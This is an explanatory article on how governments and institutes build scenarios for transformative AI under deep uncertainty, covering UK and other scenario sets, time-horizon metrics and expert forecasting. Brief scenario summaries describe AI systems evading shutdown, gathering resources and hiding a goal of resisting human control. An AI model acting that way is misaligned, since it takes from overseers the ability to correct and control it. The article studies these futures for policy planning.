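# How public bodies plan scenarios under deep uncertainty about transformative AI

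## Scenarios, forecasts and deep uncertainty

Scenario planning means writing several accounts of the future and checking how a plan would fare in each. Military strategists, oil companies and climate scientists have used it for decades. Governments and international organisations now use it to prepare for artificial intelligence (AI), whose pace and effects nobody can predict with confidence. The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly rich democracies, published a set of AI scenarios in February 2026, and the UK Government Office for Science published five for 2030 that June. These scenarios are meant to let officials settle practical matters, such as how much to spend on retraining or which powers to give a regulator, without first agreeing on what AI will do.

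Scenario planning makes the most sense if some questions about the future have no trustworthy probabilities. Much of the history of this idea is in economics.

### Risk, uncertainty and deep uncertainty

In *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit* (1921), the American economist Frank Knight pointed out that people use the word "risk" for two different things. He kept the word for uncertainty that can be measured, which he argued "is not in effect an uncertainty at all". For example, an insurer with records of many thousands of house fires does not know which house will burn next year, but can estimate how many will and so can price a policy. Knight reserved "uncertainty" for cases where nobody can measure the odds, as when a founder brings out a product with no precedent. He used the distinction to explain profit. Competition tends to push prices down to costs, and firms can plan around measurable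 risks, so he argued that only unmeasurable uncertainty could account for the profits and losses that real firms make.

Most formal decision methods assume risk in Knight's sense. *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years* (Lempert, Popper and Bankes, 2003), a study for the American research institute RAND, calls the standard approach "predict-then-act". The analyst lists the possible futures $s_i$, gives each a probability $p_i$, works out the value $u(a, s_i)$ of every available action $a$ in every future, and recommends the action with the highest expected value, $\sum_i p_i\,u(a, s_i)$.

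In a hypothetical case, a ministry can spend £2 billion on a retraining scheme that would avert £10 billion of losses if AI displaces workers on a large scale, and would achieve nothing otherwise. On average, the scheme pays for itself if the chance of large-scale displacement is above 20%. An adviser who puts the chance at 10% will advise against it, one who puts it at 40% will advise in favour, and the calculation gives the ministry no way to choose between them. Lempert and colleagues also expect parties with a stake in the outcome to pick whichever probabilities support the policy they already want.

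Deep uncertainty refers to situations in which analysts do not know, or the parties to a decision cannot agree on, how the system works, how likely its outcomes are, or how to value them. RAND's *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty*, the institute's current introduction to the field, uses almost the same definition. The rail tunnel under the English Channel shows what can happen when forecasters do not know how the system works. Most forecasts of its passenger numbers left out competition from low-cost airlines and the way ferry operators would change their prices. Twenty years after the tunnel opened in 1994, it still carried less traffic than forecasters had expected. Better data on rail travel would have done little to correct these omissions.

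Climate researchers have long debated whether experts should give probabilities under deep uncertainty. Some hold that experts who decline leave other people to supply worse ones. Lempert and colleagues concede that a single decision-maker may well become confident in an estimate, and that scientists can sometimes agree on the odds for a physical quantity. Their case against relying on probabilities rests on decisions that involve many parties with different interests and readings of the evidence. The Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) goes further and states that uncertainty, unlike risk, "cannot be resolved by collecting more data or calculating probabilities". That is too strong for AI, where new measurements arrive every few months and settle some questions.

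### The time horizon

Many of those measurements use one unit, the time horizon. METR (Model Evaluation & Threat Research), a non-profit in Berkeley, California, times skilled professionals on a suite of software tasks and then gives an AI system the same tasks. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines the time horizon as the length of task, in human working time, at which the system should succeed at a stated rate, usually 50% or 80%. GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, has a 50% time horizon of about four minutes. As Nguyen and Fithian (2026) explain in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, this means it succeeds about half the time on tasks that take a person four minutes, such as looking up a fact on Google. METR calculates the horizon by fitting a curve, $\ln\frac{p}{1-p} = \alpha - \beta \log_2 t$, where $p$ is the chance of success and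 $t$ is the human time. At $p = 50\%$ the left side is zero, so the horizon is $t = 2^{\alpha/\beta}$. The horizon is much shorter at higher success rates. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a leading model of early 2025, had a horizon of 59 minutes at 50% but only 15 minutes at 80%, according to *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025). The time horizon measures how hard a task is, not how long a system can run unattended. The tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and a program can mark them.

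### Forecast, projection and scenario

A forecast is a statement of what will happen, or how probable it is, that can be scored later. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra (2026) revisited a forecast she had made on 14 January 2026. Her median estimate for the longest 50% time horizon at the end of the year was 24 hours, with a 20% chance that it would be below about 15 hours and a 20% chance that it would be above about 40. Seven weeks later she judged this much too conservative, because Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had already reached about 12 hours. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that by November the best models were completing tasks of about a working week, which is near the top of her range. METR had changed its task suite in the meantime, so her forecast can be scored, but only loosely.

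A projection is a calculation of what follows if a stated assumption holds, most often that a trend continues. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, which introduced the time horizon, found that it had doubled about every seven months since 2019. They calculated that if their results carried over to real software work and the trend held, AI would within five years automate many tasks that take a person a month. *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026), a paper on the economics of software, extends the same trend to a working month of 167 hours and a working year of 2,000 hours. It describes the resulting dates as an extrapolation, not a forecast of when AI will replace products.

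The forecast depends on the assumed doubling time. The best models in Kwa and colleagues' paper had a horizon of about 110 minutes. Reaching 167 hours takes about six and a half doublings, which is nearly four years at seven months each and a little over two years at four months each. Both projections are arithmetically correct, but a ministry still has to decide which rate to believe.

A scenario is a coherent account of one plausible future, written to test plans rather than to predict. In "Slow Burn", one of the five UK scenarios, AI progress slows and few organisations adopt the technology widely. In "Take-Off", AI outperforms experts at virtually all cognitive tasks while competing developers neglect safety. The Government Office for Science gives neither a probability and expects the real future to mix elements of all five. Nobody will therefore be able to score "Slow Burn" as right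 or wrong in 2030, but it will have been useful if a department used it to find a fault in a plan.

Readers often mistake scenarios for forecasts. *AI 2027*, which Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published as a scenario in 2025, is a story about AI systems that take over AI research and soon surpass people. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) treats it as an influential forecast and scores it as one, finding that its task lengths are more than 110 times those that OpenAI and Google report from their own internal work. A single vivid story with dates is easy to read as a forecast, which is one reason planners write scenarios in sets.

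### Why transformative AI qualifies

Transformative AI is AI whose effects on society would be comparable to those of the agricultural or industrial revolution. Because the definition is based on effects, test scores are not enough to determine whether a system meets it. For example, a highly capable system that hardly anyone used would not qualify.

People who study transformative AI disagree about how the system works. Nguyen and Fithian describe *AI 2027* and *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, as starkly contrasting views. In *AI 2027*, AI improves AI research, which produces better AI, and this loop runs faster than institutions can react. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to spread only as fast as organisations change, as electricity did.

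Recent evidence supports both sides. In November 2026, METR's latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), reported fast progress in the abilities that matter for AI research and growing difficulty in measuring them. METR had asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). However, another METR study that month suggested that AI might be doubling the speed of AI progress at Anthropic. The two findings are compatible, since an AI company has a great deal of work that a computer can check. It is unclear how much work elsewhere is like this. Naam compared time horizons inferred from benchmark scores with the companies' figures for their own internal work, both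 at 80% success, and found that the inferred horizons were 33 times longer than OpenAI's figure and 41 times longer than Google's.

The probabilities are no better established. Insurers can estimate fire risk from thousands of past fires, but there have been only two revolutions of the relevant size, and neither involved machines that do cognitive work. Even current capability is hard to measure. Cotra gives a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon. The trend is more certain than the individual measurements. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalyses the trend to allow for errors in the human times, and finds that the doubling time changes by less than 10% in every variation, while a plausible systematic error shifts the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. It is therefore reasonable to try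 to forecast next year's horizon. Estimating the probability of transformation from the trend also requires a model that links task length to social effects, and Kokotajlo and Narayanan disagree about that model.

People would still disagree about values even if the facts were clear. "Take-Off" combines substantial economic growth with widespread job losses and severe risks from AI systems that do not act as intended. "Slow Burn" has minimal growth, and security measures contain most of the harm. A finance minister, a trade union and a security agency could accept both descriptions and still rank the two futures differently. The UK office's own definition of deep uncertainty, a state in which outcomes and even the range of possibilities are unknown, omits such disputes. Lempert and colleagues' definition includes them, so it is more useful for AI policy.

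Specialists grade uncertainty by how much the analyst can specify. In the mildest cases, the past is a good guide and small adjustments to a model are enough. At the next level, the analyst can put probabilities on a few outcomes. Traditional scenario planning suits the level after that, where the analyst can describe a handful of plausible futures but cannot say how likely they are. Deep uncertainty is more severe still. Either there are very many plausible futures, or analysts know only that surprises will come. Transformative AI looks like deep uncertainty, yet governments usually respond with about five stories. Lempert and colleagues regard any small number of stories about the long-term future as "bound to be wrong". They proposed using computers to test policies against hundreds to millions of futures, a method they named robust decision making.

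### From RAND and Shell to government

The small set of stories became the standard tool for historical reasons. In the 1950s Herman Kahn, a strategist at RAND, wrote accounts of how a nuclear war might begin and unfold, which he called "scenarios", a word borrowed from the film industry. No such war had taken place, so he had no frequencies to work from. Pierre Wack brought the method into business at the oil company Royal Dutch Shell. In the early 1970s his team presented Shell's managers with a future in which oil prices rose steeply, as they did in 1973. Lempert and colleagues retell a story that Shell reacted faster than others when oil prices fell in the 1980s because its managers had already thought through such a fall. The story is famous, but it concerns one company and comes from Peter Schwartz, who had run scenario planning there.

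Schwartz also wrote down the procedure that many planners still follow. A group names the decision it faces and lists the outside forces that could affect it. It ranks those forces by importance and by uncertainty, and builds scenarios that differ on the forces that rank high on both, called critical uncertainties. The group then writes a story for each combination of outcomes, checks that the story is consistent, and tests its policies against all the stories. Some groups also choose signposts, which are indicators they will watch to see which scenario is developing.

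Governments adopted the method in the 1990s. Singapore, which had learned it from Shell, opened a scenario planning office under its prime minister in 1995, and Britain began a national foresight programme around the same time. The UN's climate panel used six computer models to build 40 scenarios of greenhouse gas emissions, grouped into four families. Lempert and colleagues observe that the scenarios came from a consensus report and that none described a deeply unpleasant future.

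The institutions that grew out of this period now produce AI scenarios. The Government Office for Science, which advises British ministers on science, wrote its first set in 2023 and worked on the 2026 set with the AI Security Institute and the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. The OECD's Strategic Foresight Unit shares an Expert Group on AI Futures with the organisation's AI policy staff, and the group held a scenario exercise in November 2023. The unit also runs collective forecasting exercises to give governments probability estimates alongside the scenarios.

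All of these bodies face three difficulties. First, they depend on experts, who consistently underestimate how likely they are to be surprised, as Lempert and colleagues note from the psychological literature. Second, they answer to ministers and member states, who have positions to defend and therefore reasons to prefer a confident number or to leave out an embarrassing scenario. Third, they work slowly compared with the pace of AI development. The first British AI scenarios were not published until April 2025. The Government Office for Science reports that the 50% time horizon rose from about 4 minutes in March 2024 to 12 hours in February 2026, a 180-fold increase in less than two years. If it kept doubling every four months, it would grow about 4,000-fold between reviews for a department that reviewed its AI strategy every four years.

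## How a government builds a set of AI scenarios

The Government Office for Science (GO-Science) built its AI scenarios by listing many possible futures and discarding most of them. It documented its method for the 2023 and 2026 sets, so readers can trace where the scenarios came from and see which futures are missing.

### From 32 futures to five

The first set is GO-Science's *AI 2030 Scenarios* (2025), which a team wrote in 2023 with help from more than 70 experts in universities, companies and government. The team worked quickly because the scenarios had to inform the AI Safety Summit that Britain hosted that November, and it warned that it might have missed some evidence as a result.

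The team used desk research and workshops to list 27 uncertain factors, such as the supply of computer chips, public feeling about AI and the level of global conflict. It grouped these into five critical uncertainties: the capability of AI, ownership and access, safety, how much people and businesses use AI, and geopolitics. For each, it described two extreme but plausible outcomes for 2030. At the low end of capability, systems improve gradually and only respond to requests under human oversight. At the high end, an early form of artificial general intelligence sets its own goals, improves itself and acts in the physical world.

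Two outcomes on each of five axes give $2^5 = 32$ combinations. The team called the two-outcome axes "unrealistically binary" and used them only to narrow the options. It removed combinations that were implausible or incoherent, which left 13. Experts then voted to help pick the five most diverse and interesting. After the vote, the team wrote full narratives for these five and restored the detail missing from the two-outcome axes by placing each future on a scale from 1 to 5 on every axis.

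### A worked consistency check

Analysts narrow the 32 combinations to 13 using general morphological analysis. They check each pair of outcomes from different axes and rule out the pairs that cannot plausibly occur together. They then remove every combination that contains one of those pairs.

In a small example, a group uses three axes, each with a high and a low outcome: capability, adoption (how widely and deeply people use AI) and labour displacement (how far AI replaces workers). These give eight combinations. The Government Office for Science holds that significant displacement would require higher adoption. If the group accepts this, it rules out low adoption with high displacement, which removes two combinations. The office also expects adoption to increase with capability. If the group treats that expectation as a rule and excludes high capability with low adoption, it removes one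 more combination, leaving five.

| Capability | Adoption | Displacement | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Low | Low | Stays |
| Low | Low | High | Goes: displacement needs adoption |
| Low | High | Low | Stays |
| Low | High | High | Stays |
| High | Low | Low | Goes only if capability always brings adoption |
| High | Low | High | Goes: displacement needs adoption |
| High | High | Low | Stays |
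| High | High | High | Stays |

These two rules have different strengths. Ritchey (2022), in *General Morphological Analysis*, distinguishes contradictions in terms from relationships that are highly improbable on practical grounds. He adds a third category, normative constraints, which analysts must use with care and label clearly. Low adoption with high displacement is close to a contradiction in terms, since software can't replace many workers if few organizations use it. Ruling out high capability with low adoption relies on an assumption about how people behave. A hospital, for example, might decline to use an excellent diagnostic system because nobody has settled who is liable for its mistakes.

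Even the near-contradiction between low adoption and high job displacement depends on definitions. At the office's lowest level of adoption, people and firms still use AI regularly, but mostly for certain tasks and in certain sectors, and the office notes that such uneven use could displace many workers. A group that ruled out this combination without discussing the definitions would exclude a real possibility. In *Principles of Cross-Consistency Assessment in General Morphological Modelling*, Ritchey (2015) treats testing the clarity of concepts as one purpose of the check.

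Checking pairs of outcomes saves a lot of work on large problems. With $n$ axes and $k$ outcomes on each, there are $k^n$ combinations but only $\frac{n(n-1)}{2}k^2$ pairs. With five axes of two outcomes each, there are 40 pairs and 32 combinations, so the British team of 2023 saved no effort, though working in pairs makes a group give a reason for each deletion. With six axes of five outcomes each, there are 375 pairs and 15,625 combinations, and each pair struck out removes 625 combinations. Ritchey puts the typical reduction at 90% or even 99%, while the British team cut 32 combinations to 13, a reduction of 59%.

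Passing the check does not make a future likely, and the experts of 2023 were voting for variety, so the five futures are not a sample of what is likely to happen. The experts thought high capability fitted best with controlled access, because large technology firms would probably reach it first. But GO-Science kept "Unpredictable Advanced AI", in which open source developers release highly capable systems, and gave it the top score for both capability and openness. It also kept "AI Disappoints", which combines slow progress with controlled access, although the experts expected slow progress to let open source developers catch up. Both futures are still useful for testing plans. For example, a regulator that intends to supervise a handful of large companies would find that, in "Unpredictable Advanced AI", it does not supervise the developers of the dangerous systems.

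### The 2026 revision

For the second set, the Government Office for Science kept the method and most of the axes but rewrote the evidence behind them. It made labour displacement a sixth axis because peer reviewers felt the old axis for use mixed up how widely people use AI with its effect on jobs. Six axes scored from 1 to 5 allow $5^6 = 15{,}625$ combinations, but this is not a count of futures anyone compared, since the office describes no new round of elimination or voting. Four of the five new stories are based on stories in the 2023 set. Experts and officials from 13 government bodies tested the new versions in workshops and peer review.

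The scores are relative to what the office considers plausible by 2030. A 1 for capability still means systems substantially better than those of mid-2026, and a 1 for adoption still means widespread use. A 5 for distribution means that many companies and countries compete at the frontier and that anyone can afford the best systems. A 5 for security means that AI acts as intended and stays under human control. A high score can be bad, since a 5 for displacement means that AI mainly replaces workers instead of helping them.

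| Scenario | Capability | Distribution and access | Security | Adoption | Labour displacement | Global cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | 1 | 3 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Open Frontier | 1 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Augmented Growth | 3 | 3 | 5 | 4 | 2 | 5 |
| Transformation Economy | 3 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| Take-Off | 5 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 1 |

In an annex that compares the two sets, however, the office gives Slow Burn a 2 for access instead of a 3.

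### The five futures

In Slow Burn, progress slows after 2028 because computing power and specialist data are in short supply and current designs have limits. AI writes nearly all code, but people still have to step in occasionally. A market correction in 2028 holds back British growth without causing a recession. Worries about liability and reliability, and considerable public opposition, stop most organisations from giving AI much autonomy. Job losses fall mainly on junior staff who do routine work. The office compares the pace of adoption to that of electricity in the early twentieth century.

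Open Frontier has the same capability score but a very different outcome. Open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify, have narrowed the gap with the models that companies keep to themselves. Cheap open models spread quickly through technology, finance and professional services, where many firms lay off junior staff and some middle managers. Criminals and hostile states can strip the safeguards from the same models, and attacks generally outpace defences. Operators occasionally lose control of AI systems, which then gather resources and evade shutdown. Comparing the two scenarios suggests that a department worried about misuse should monitor who can obtain AI as closely as it monitors what the best AI can do.

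Augmented Growth and Transformation Economy also have the same capability score, and the office describes their technology in almost the same words. In both, AI matches an average person at most cognitive tasks and completes work that could take an experienced person a month or longer. In Augmented Growth, law, custom and a shortage of computing power keep people involved in most tasks. Most firms use AI to produce more instead of cutting staff, so unemployment stays stable and real wages grow as fast as they did in the 2000s.

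In Transformation Economy, most firms automate many of the jobs that people can do remotely. Only half of those who lose their jobs find new ones, and unemployment rises to recession levels. The fall in consumer spending cancels almost all the growth that economists would expect from such capable AI. Two American companies supply most users, and much of the profit leaves Britain. The Treasury would therefore face opposite tax and welfare forecasts with the same technology, and a better forecast of AI capability would not help it decide which to prepare for.

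Take-Off begins when AI takes over AI research and speeds up its own development. From 2029, the leading systems outperform experts at almost all cognitive tasks. The most advanced system has acquired goals during training that it conceals well, including a drive to resist human control. Developers dismiss the warning signs because the United States and China are racing each other. Economic growth returns to post-war boom levels, while unemployment rises above recession levels. A partnership between the US government and leading companies controls the best systems, and the public gets systems that are about six months behind them.

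### What the design gains and hides

Leaving out likelihoods means departments don't have to argue about them, and it discourages planning only for the most likely scenario. However, it also leaves departments without guidance on how much to spend preparing for Take-Off, which could end in an existential threat, compared with Slow Burn.

Judgements about likelihood also enter in other ways. In its key findings, the office expects the market for leading AI to remain highly concentrated towards 2030, which implies that the open market in the Open Frontier scenario is unlikely. It also reports that adoption is rapid and extensive "in most futures", but because the futures were chosen for their contrasts, the number that share a feature is little evidence of how likely that feature is. The health department made its own judgement when it adapted the set, leaving out both slow scenarios.

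All five scenarios are meant to exclude any policy intervention by the British government, so that officials can add a policy and see what difference it makes. This makes the futures worse than they need be. In 2023 GO-Science conceded that it was implausible for the government to do nothing before 2030, and it left out largely favourable futures because most of the experts thought that these would need government action. Augmented Growth, which was new in 2026, makes the set less gloomy but breaks the rule. In it, the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance that includes Britain, have established shared safety standards for the most capable systems, and British ministers would have had to agree to them. A team could not use Augmented Growth to test whether Britain should join such standards, because Britain has already joined them in the scenario.

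The 2030 horizon keeps the scenarios close to current evidence, but it leaves little time for events in the faster ones. In Transformation Economy and Take-Off, the decisive capabilities arrive only from 2029, so the collapse of entry-level recruitment, the mass layoffs and, in Take-Off, AI's control over critical systems all have to follow within about a year. Slower consequences, such as the automation of physical work and a possible new social contract, appear only in brief outlooks to 2040.

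The assumption that capability drives adoption limits the set more than any other. Every scenario that scores 3 or more for capability scores at least 4 for adoption. The office reasons that more reliable systems have more uses and earn more trust. It also admits that adoption could stay low despite high capability if access is tight or if law, regulation and culture stand in the way. The 2023 set contained such a future, "Unpredictable Advanced AI", which scored 5 for capability and 2 for use, but the 2026 revision merged it into Take-Off and lost the combination. The revision also lost the only future that paired very capable AI with open access, and no 2026 scenario with a capability score above 1 scores more than 3 for distribution.

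The missing future, in which AI is capable but little used, is quite plausible. According to figures cited by the Government Office for Science, only about one in four firms used AI in 2026, and in those firms fewer than a third of employees did. Such a future would be unsurprising on Narayanan and Kapoor's view of adoption. It would also be awkward for a finance ministry that has budgeted for growth from AI, because the technology would work as promised but not bring in the expected tax revenue.

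### The slowest future and the evidence of late 2026

Slow Burn and Open Frontier assume the same AI capabilities in 2030. In software engineering, cybersecurity and optimisation, where a computer can often check the answer, AI outperforms experts and completes tasks that would take a skilled person days. It is still limited at producing novel insights and at open-ended work, and skilled people are still better at strategy, negotiation and sensitive judgement calls. The office includes mathematics among the fields where AI far outperforms experts only in its middle trajectory, which underlies Augmented Growth and Transformation Economy.

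By the end of 2026, AI already matched part of this description. Faisal's figure for the best models in November, about a working week, is within the "days" that the office allows for 2030, although models manage only shorter tasks at high success rates. The limit on novel insights was also less certain than the slow scenarios suggest. When the office published those scenarios in June, it noted "emerging signs of progress" on novel insights in its own review of the evidence.

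There is less evidence that AI is improving at judgement. METR's staff did not find the tests that models designed for them useful. This was the staff's own opinion of a single exercise, but designing a good test is the kind of open-ended work that people still do better than AI in the slow scenarios. According to the office, one reason to expect such a gap is that developers can train AI more effectively where a computer can mark the answers, and gains in mathematics and coding may not carry over to forming hypotheses or designing experiments.

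The slow trajectory is therefore out of date for work that a computer can check. It now implies almost no progress on such work between late 2026 and 2030, which is hard to reconcile with the office's own storyline, in which progress slows only after 2028. For open-ended work, it is still a reasonable account of a slow future. A department that uses Slow Burn or Open Frontier should raise the assumed ability wherever a computer can check the answer, including in parts of mathematics, and can leave it unchanged for other work.

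### How other groups built theirs

The Centre for Future Generations (CFG), an independent institute, used the same basic method for *Advanced AI Possible Futures*, which it completed in April 2025. Its staff started with 25 factors and kept nine that seemed relevant to decisions and reasonably independent of one another. They turned each into a yes-or-no question, such as whether AI agents can speed up AI research at least threefold, or whether at least 20 countries and regions, including the United States, the European Union and China, have a binding agreement that restricts the most powerful models. The nine questions give 512 combinations. The staff struck out pairs and triplets of answers, grouped what remained into about ten stories, and revised these with 20 outside experts, excluding people with direct ties to industry. Like the British office, they assigned no likelihoods.

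CFG published examples of its deletions, one of which shows how an inconsistent definition can make the check unreliable. The staff removed futures that combined a clear front-runner, at least a year ahead of every competitor, with a narrow American lead over China, unless there was an international agreement. They had defined a narrow lead as less than a year, but when they explained the deletion, they described it as at least a year. If the lead is less than a year, an American front-runner is impossible, with or without an agreement. If it is at least a year, the two conditions are compatible, because an American company a year ahead of every competitor is also a year ahead of China.

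The institute also dropped futures in which powerful open-weight models circulate without large-scale misuse. It accepted that these were plausible but considered misuse more relevant to policy. This resembles a normative constraint in Ritchey's sense, and the institute labels it clearly. Even so, a government that relied on the scenario set to decide whether to restrict open models would see their dangers and few of their benefits.

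Unlike in the British set, governments act in some of these stories. This lets readers follow what happens after countries agree to limit AI, but it makes the stories less useful as a neutral background for testing such an agreement. CFG also goes further than the British office on adoption. It treats both the uptake of AI and job losses as consequences of other factors, mainly how capable the systems are, and leaves them out of its nine questions. Its method was therefore not designed to explore a future in which AI is highly capable but few organisations use it.

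Kilian, Ventura and Bailey (2022), in *Examining The Differential Risk from High-Level Artificial Intelligence*, asked experts how likely different outcomes were. All three worked at the US government's National Intelligence University, though they were not stating official policy. They divided the future of AI into 14 dimensions with three or four outcomes each. Choosing one outcome per dimension gives 15,116,544 combinations, but there are fewer than 1,000 pairs of outcomes from different dimensions. Their survey drew 79 responses on likelihood and 42 on impact, and they noted that many experts found impact harder to judge.

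The likelihood scores can rank the three periods in which advanced general AI might arrive, but a ministry could not put them into an expected-value calculation. Respondents gave 66 out of 100 to arrival in 20 to 40 years, 42 to arrival in under 20 years and 43 to arrival in more than 40. These periods do not overlap, so their probabilities could not add up to more than 100, but the scores add up to 151. Kilian and colleagues had told respondents to rate each outcome independently.

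## What experts can and cannot tell the planners

Scenario teams rely on experts even when they avoid probabilities. The British office had experts vote on which futures to keep, and CFG revised its stories with 20 outsiders. Other organisations ask experts for dates and percentages. Enough of those dates have now passed to show which kinds of AI questions experts answer well.

### Four ways to ask

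Interviews are the simplest method. An expert can explain how something works and object to a badly framed question. But the interviewers choose the experts, and nobody can score the answers afterwards because words such as "likely" mean different things to different people.

The Delphi method, which RAND researchers developed in the 1950s, collects experts' written answers over several rounds. The experts answer separately and anonymously, a facilitator sends everyone a summary of the answers and reasons, and the experts may then revise their answers. Anonymity stops a senior person from dominating the group. The answers usually converge, but people who are unsure tend to move towards the median whether or not it is right, so agreement in the last round is weak evidence of accuracy.

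In a probability survey, researchers ask hundreds or thousands of people the same numerical questions. They can score the answers and see how far respondents disagree. But most respondents think only briefly about each question, and small changes in wording can change the results a lot.

The mathematician Roger Cooke devised a method that gives more weight to experts who have shown good judgement. Analysts first put test questions to each expert, to which the analysts know the answers. For each question the expert gives a low value, a median and a high value, chosen so that the truth should fall below the low value 5% of the time and above the high value 5% of the time. These three numbers mark out four ranges, and the truth should land in them 5%, 45%, 45% and 5% of the time. With $p_i$ for these expected shares and $s_i$ for the shares the expert actually achieves over $N$ questions, the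 analysts calculate

$$D = 2N \sum_i s_i \ln\frac{s_i}{p_i}$$

The expert's calibration score is roughly the chance that a perfectly calibrated person would get a $D$ at least this large by bad luck. The analysts multiply it by a second score, which is higher for narrower ranges, and use the product to set the expert's weight.

Suppose there are 20 test questions. An overconfident expert gives ranges so narrow that the truth lands in each of the four intervals five times, which gives a $D$ of 20.4 and a calibration score of about 0.00014. For a second expert, the counts are two, eight, nine and one, which gives a $D$ of 0.9 and a score of 0.83, so the overconfident expert will hardly count by comparison, however eminent.

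The method works only if skill on the test questions carries over to the questions planners need answered. Planners can write many test questions about benchmark scores, but none about how an economy adjusts to machines that outperform most of its workforce.

### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) is a monthly survey of probability forecasts run by the Forecasting Research Institute. The panel's members are AI scientists, industry leaders, policy researchers, economists and "superforecasters", people with an exceptional record in forecasting tournaments. Members of the public answer many of the same questions. Because the same people return, the institute can track how their views change.

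The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports the results of the eighth wave, which ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026. Two questions were about METR's time horizon at 80% success.

| Group | Median year for tasks of 8 hours or more | Median for the longest horizon by the end of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Experts | 2030 | 3.4 hours |
| Superforecasters | 2028 | 3.5 hours |
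| Public | 2037 | 3 hours |

The experts' two median forecasts are hard to reconcile. The longest horizon when the survey opened was 1.5 hours, and to reach 3.4 hours by December it would have to double about every seven months, which was the long-run trend. Going from 3.4 hours to eight takes only one and a quarter more doublings, yet the median expert allowed three to four years for them. Either the experts expected progress almost to stop after 2026, or many of them answered the two questions without comparing their answers.

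The forecast for 2026 already looked too low before the survey closed. On 8 May, with more than seven months of the year left, METR put a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model at 3 hours 6 minutes. Faisal's November figure for the best models, about a working week, is probably for 50% success. If the 80% horizon is still about a quarter of the 50% one, as it was for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, it is now around ten hours, and AI has already passed what the median expert expected in 2030. Ten hours may be somewhat high. Benjamin Todd, a writer on AI who also sits on the panel, had forecast six hours by the end of the year, and in October he judged this to be on track in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026).

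The panel's long-range answers are harder to check but closer to what a planner wants to know. The institute asked how AI will rank by 2040 on a ten-level scale of technologies. Level 8 is a technology of the century, such as electricity, and level 9 a technology of the millennium, such as agriculture. Experts gave an average of 35% to level 8, 24% to level 9 and 11% to level 10, and superforecasters gave almost the same. Both groups therefore saw about a one-in-three chance that AI will matter at least as much as agriculture did. A reasonable government would plan for that outcome alongside others.

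These views are also changing, though slowly. Among the 264 experts and superforecasters who had answered the same question in mid-2025, the experts' average rose by 0.2 levels and the superforecasters' by 0.39. About three-quarters stayed within one level of their earlier answer.

### How earlier forecasts turned out

The research group Epoch AI scored 421 people's forecasts of what would happen in AI during 2025. Most of the forecasters had come through social media and a newsletter, and half expected machines that outperform people at every task by 2030, so they were not a cross-section of experts. Their median forecasts compare with the results as follows.

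| Question about the end of 2025 | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Open-ended machine learning problems (human expert = 1) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| Very hard mathematics with checkable answers | 40% | 40.7% |
| Small repairs to real software | 88% | 80.9% |
| Simple computer use | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybersecurity competition tasks | 62% | 82% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
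| Americans who name technology as the country's top problem | 2% | 0.6% |

The forecasters did well on most of the benchmarks, where they had a trend to extend, but worse on events in the wider world. They underestimated revenue, partly because the survey's starting figure was several months old. But even from the correct starting point, the "2-3×" growth that many respondents assumed would have given at most $19 billion. They also gave only a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its rating for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risk to "high" during the year, and it did. That result alone would prove little, because events with a 30% chance happen fairly often. But many of the forecasters had said they did not expect models to give real help to novices, and this turned out to be wrong.

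Respondents who expected human-level machines by 2030 were about as accurate on one-year questions as those who expected them later. Cooke's method, which weights panel members by their accuracy, would therefore have given no reason to prefer either group if it had used those questions, although the disagreement over timelines is the one a planner most needs to settle.

Most of the larger errors about capability have been underestimates. In late 2025, LEAP's median expert expected the best score on a set of hard programming problems to reach 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* records that GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed, though the set had only 15 problems, of which it solved five. The underestimate in mathematics was larger. Todd cites a December 2024 survey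 of more than 1,000 AI researchers, in which the median respondent expected AI to solve a famous open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, in about 2054. In September 2026, OpenAI published a computer-checked solution to the Millennium Prize problem on the equations of fluid flow, according to Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* (2026).

Making every forecast faster to correct for this would still be a mistake. As the table shows, forecasters overestimated public concern and one of the software benchmarks. Most of them expected no large effect on GDP or employment by 2026, and Todd agrees that there has been none. Progress has also been slower than in *AI 2027*. Two members of the team behind it, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that progress had run at about 65% of the pace in the story, a figure they later raised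 to 75%.

A forecaster's skill gives limited protection against error. Cotra came third among the 421 forecasters for 2025, but she abandoned her 2026 forecast after seven weeks. She had reasoned carefully from the long-run trend, which pointed to a 50% horizon of a little under 20 hours by December, and raised this to 24 because the trend might have sped up. In March, she guessed that the year-end figure would be over 100 hours. If the November figure of about a working week is right, her January median was too low and her March guess will probably prove too high.

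### The AI Futures Project changes its mind

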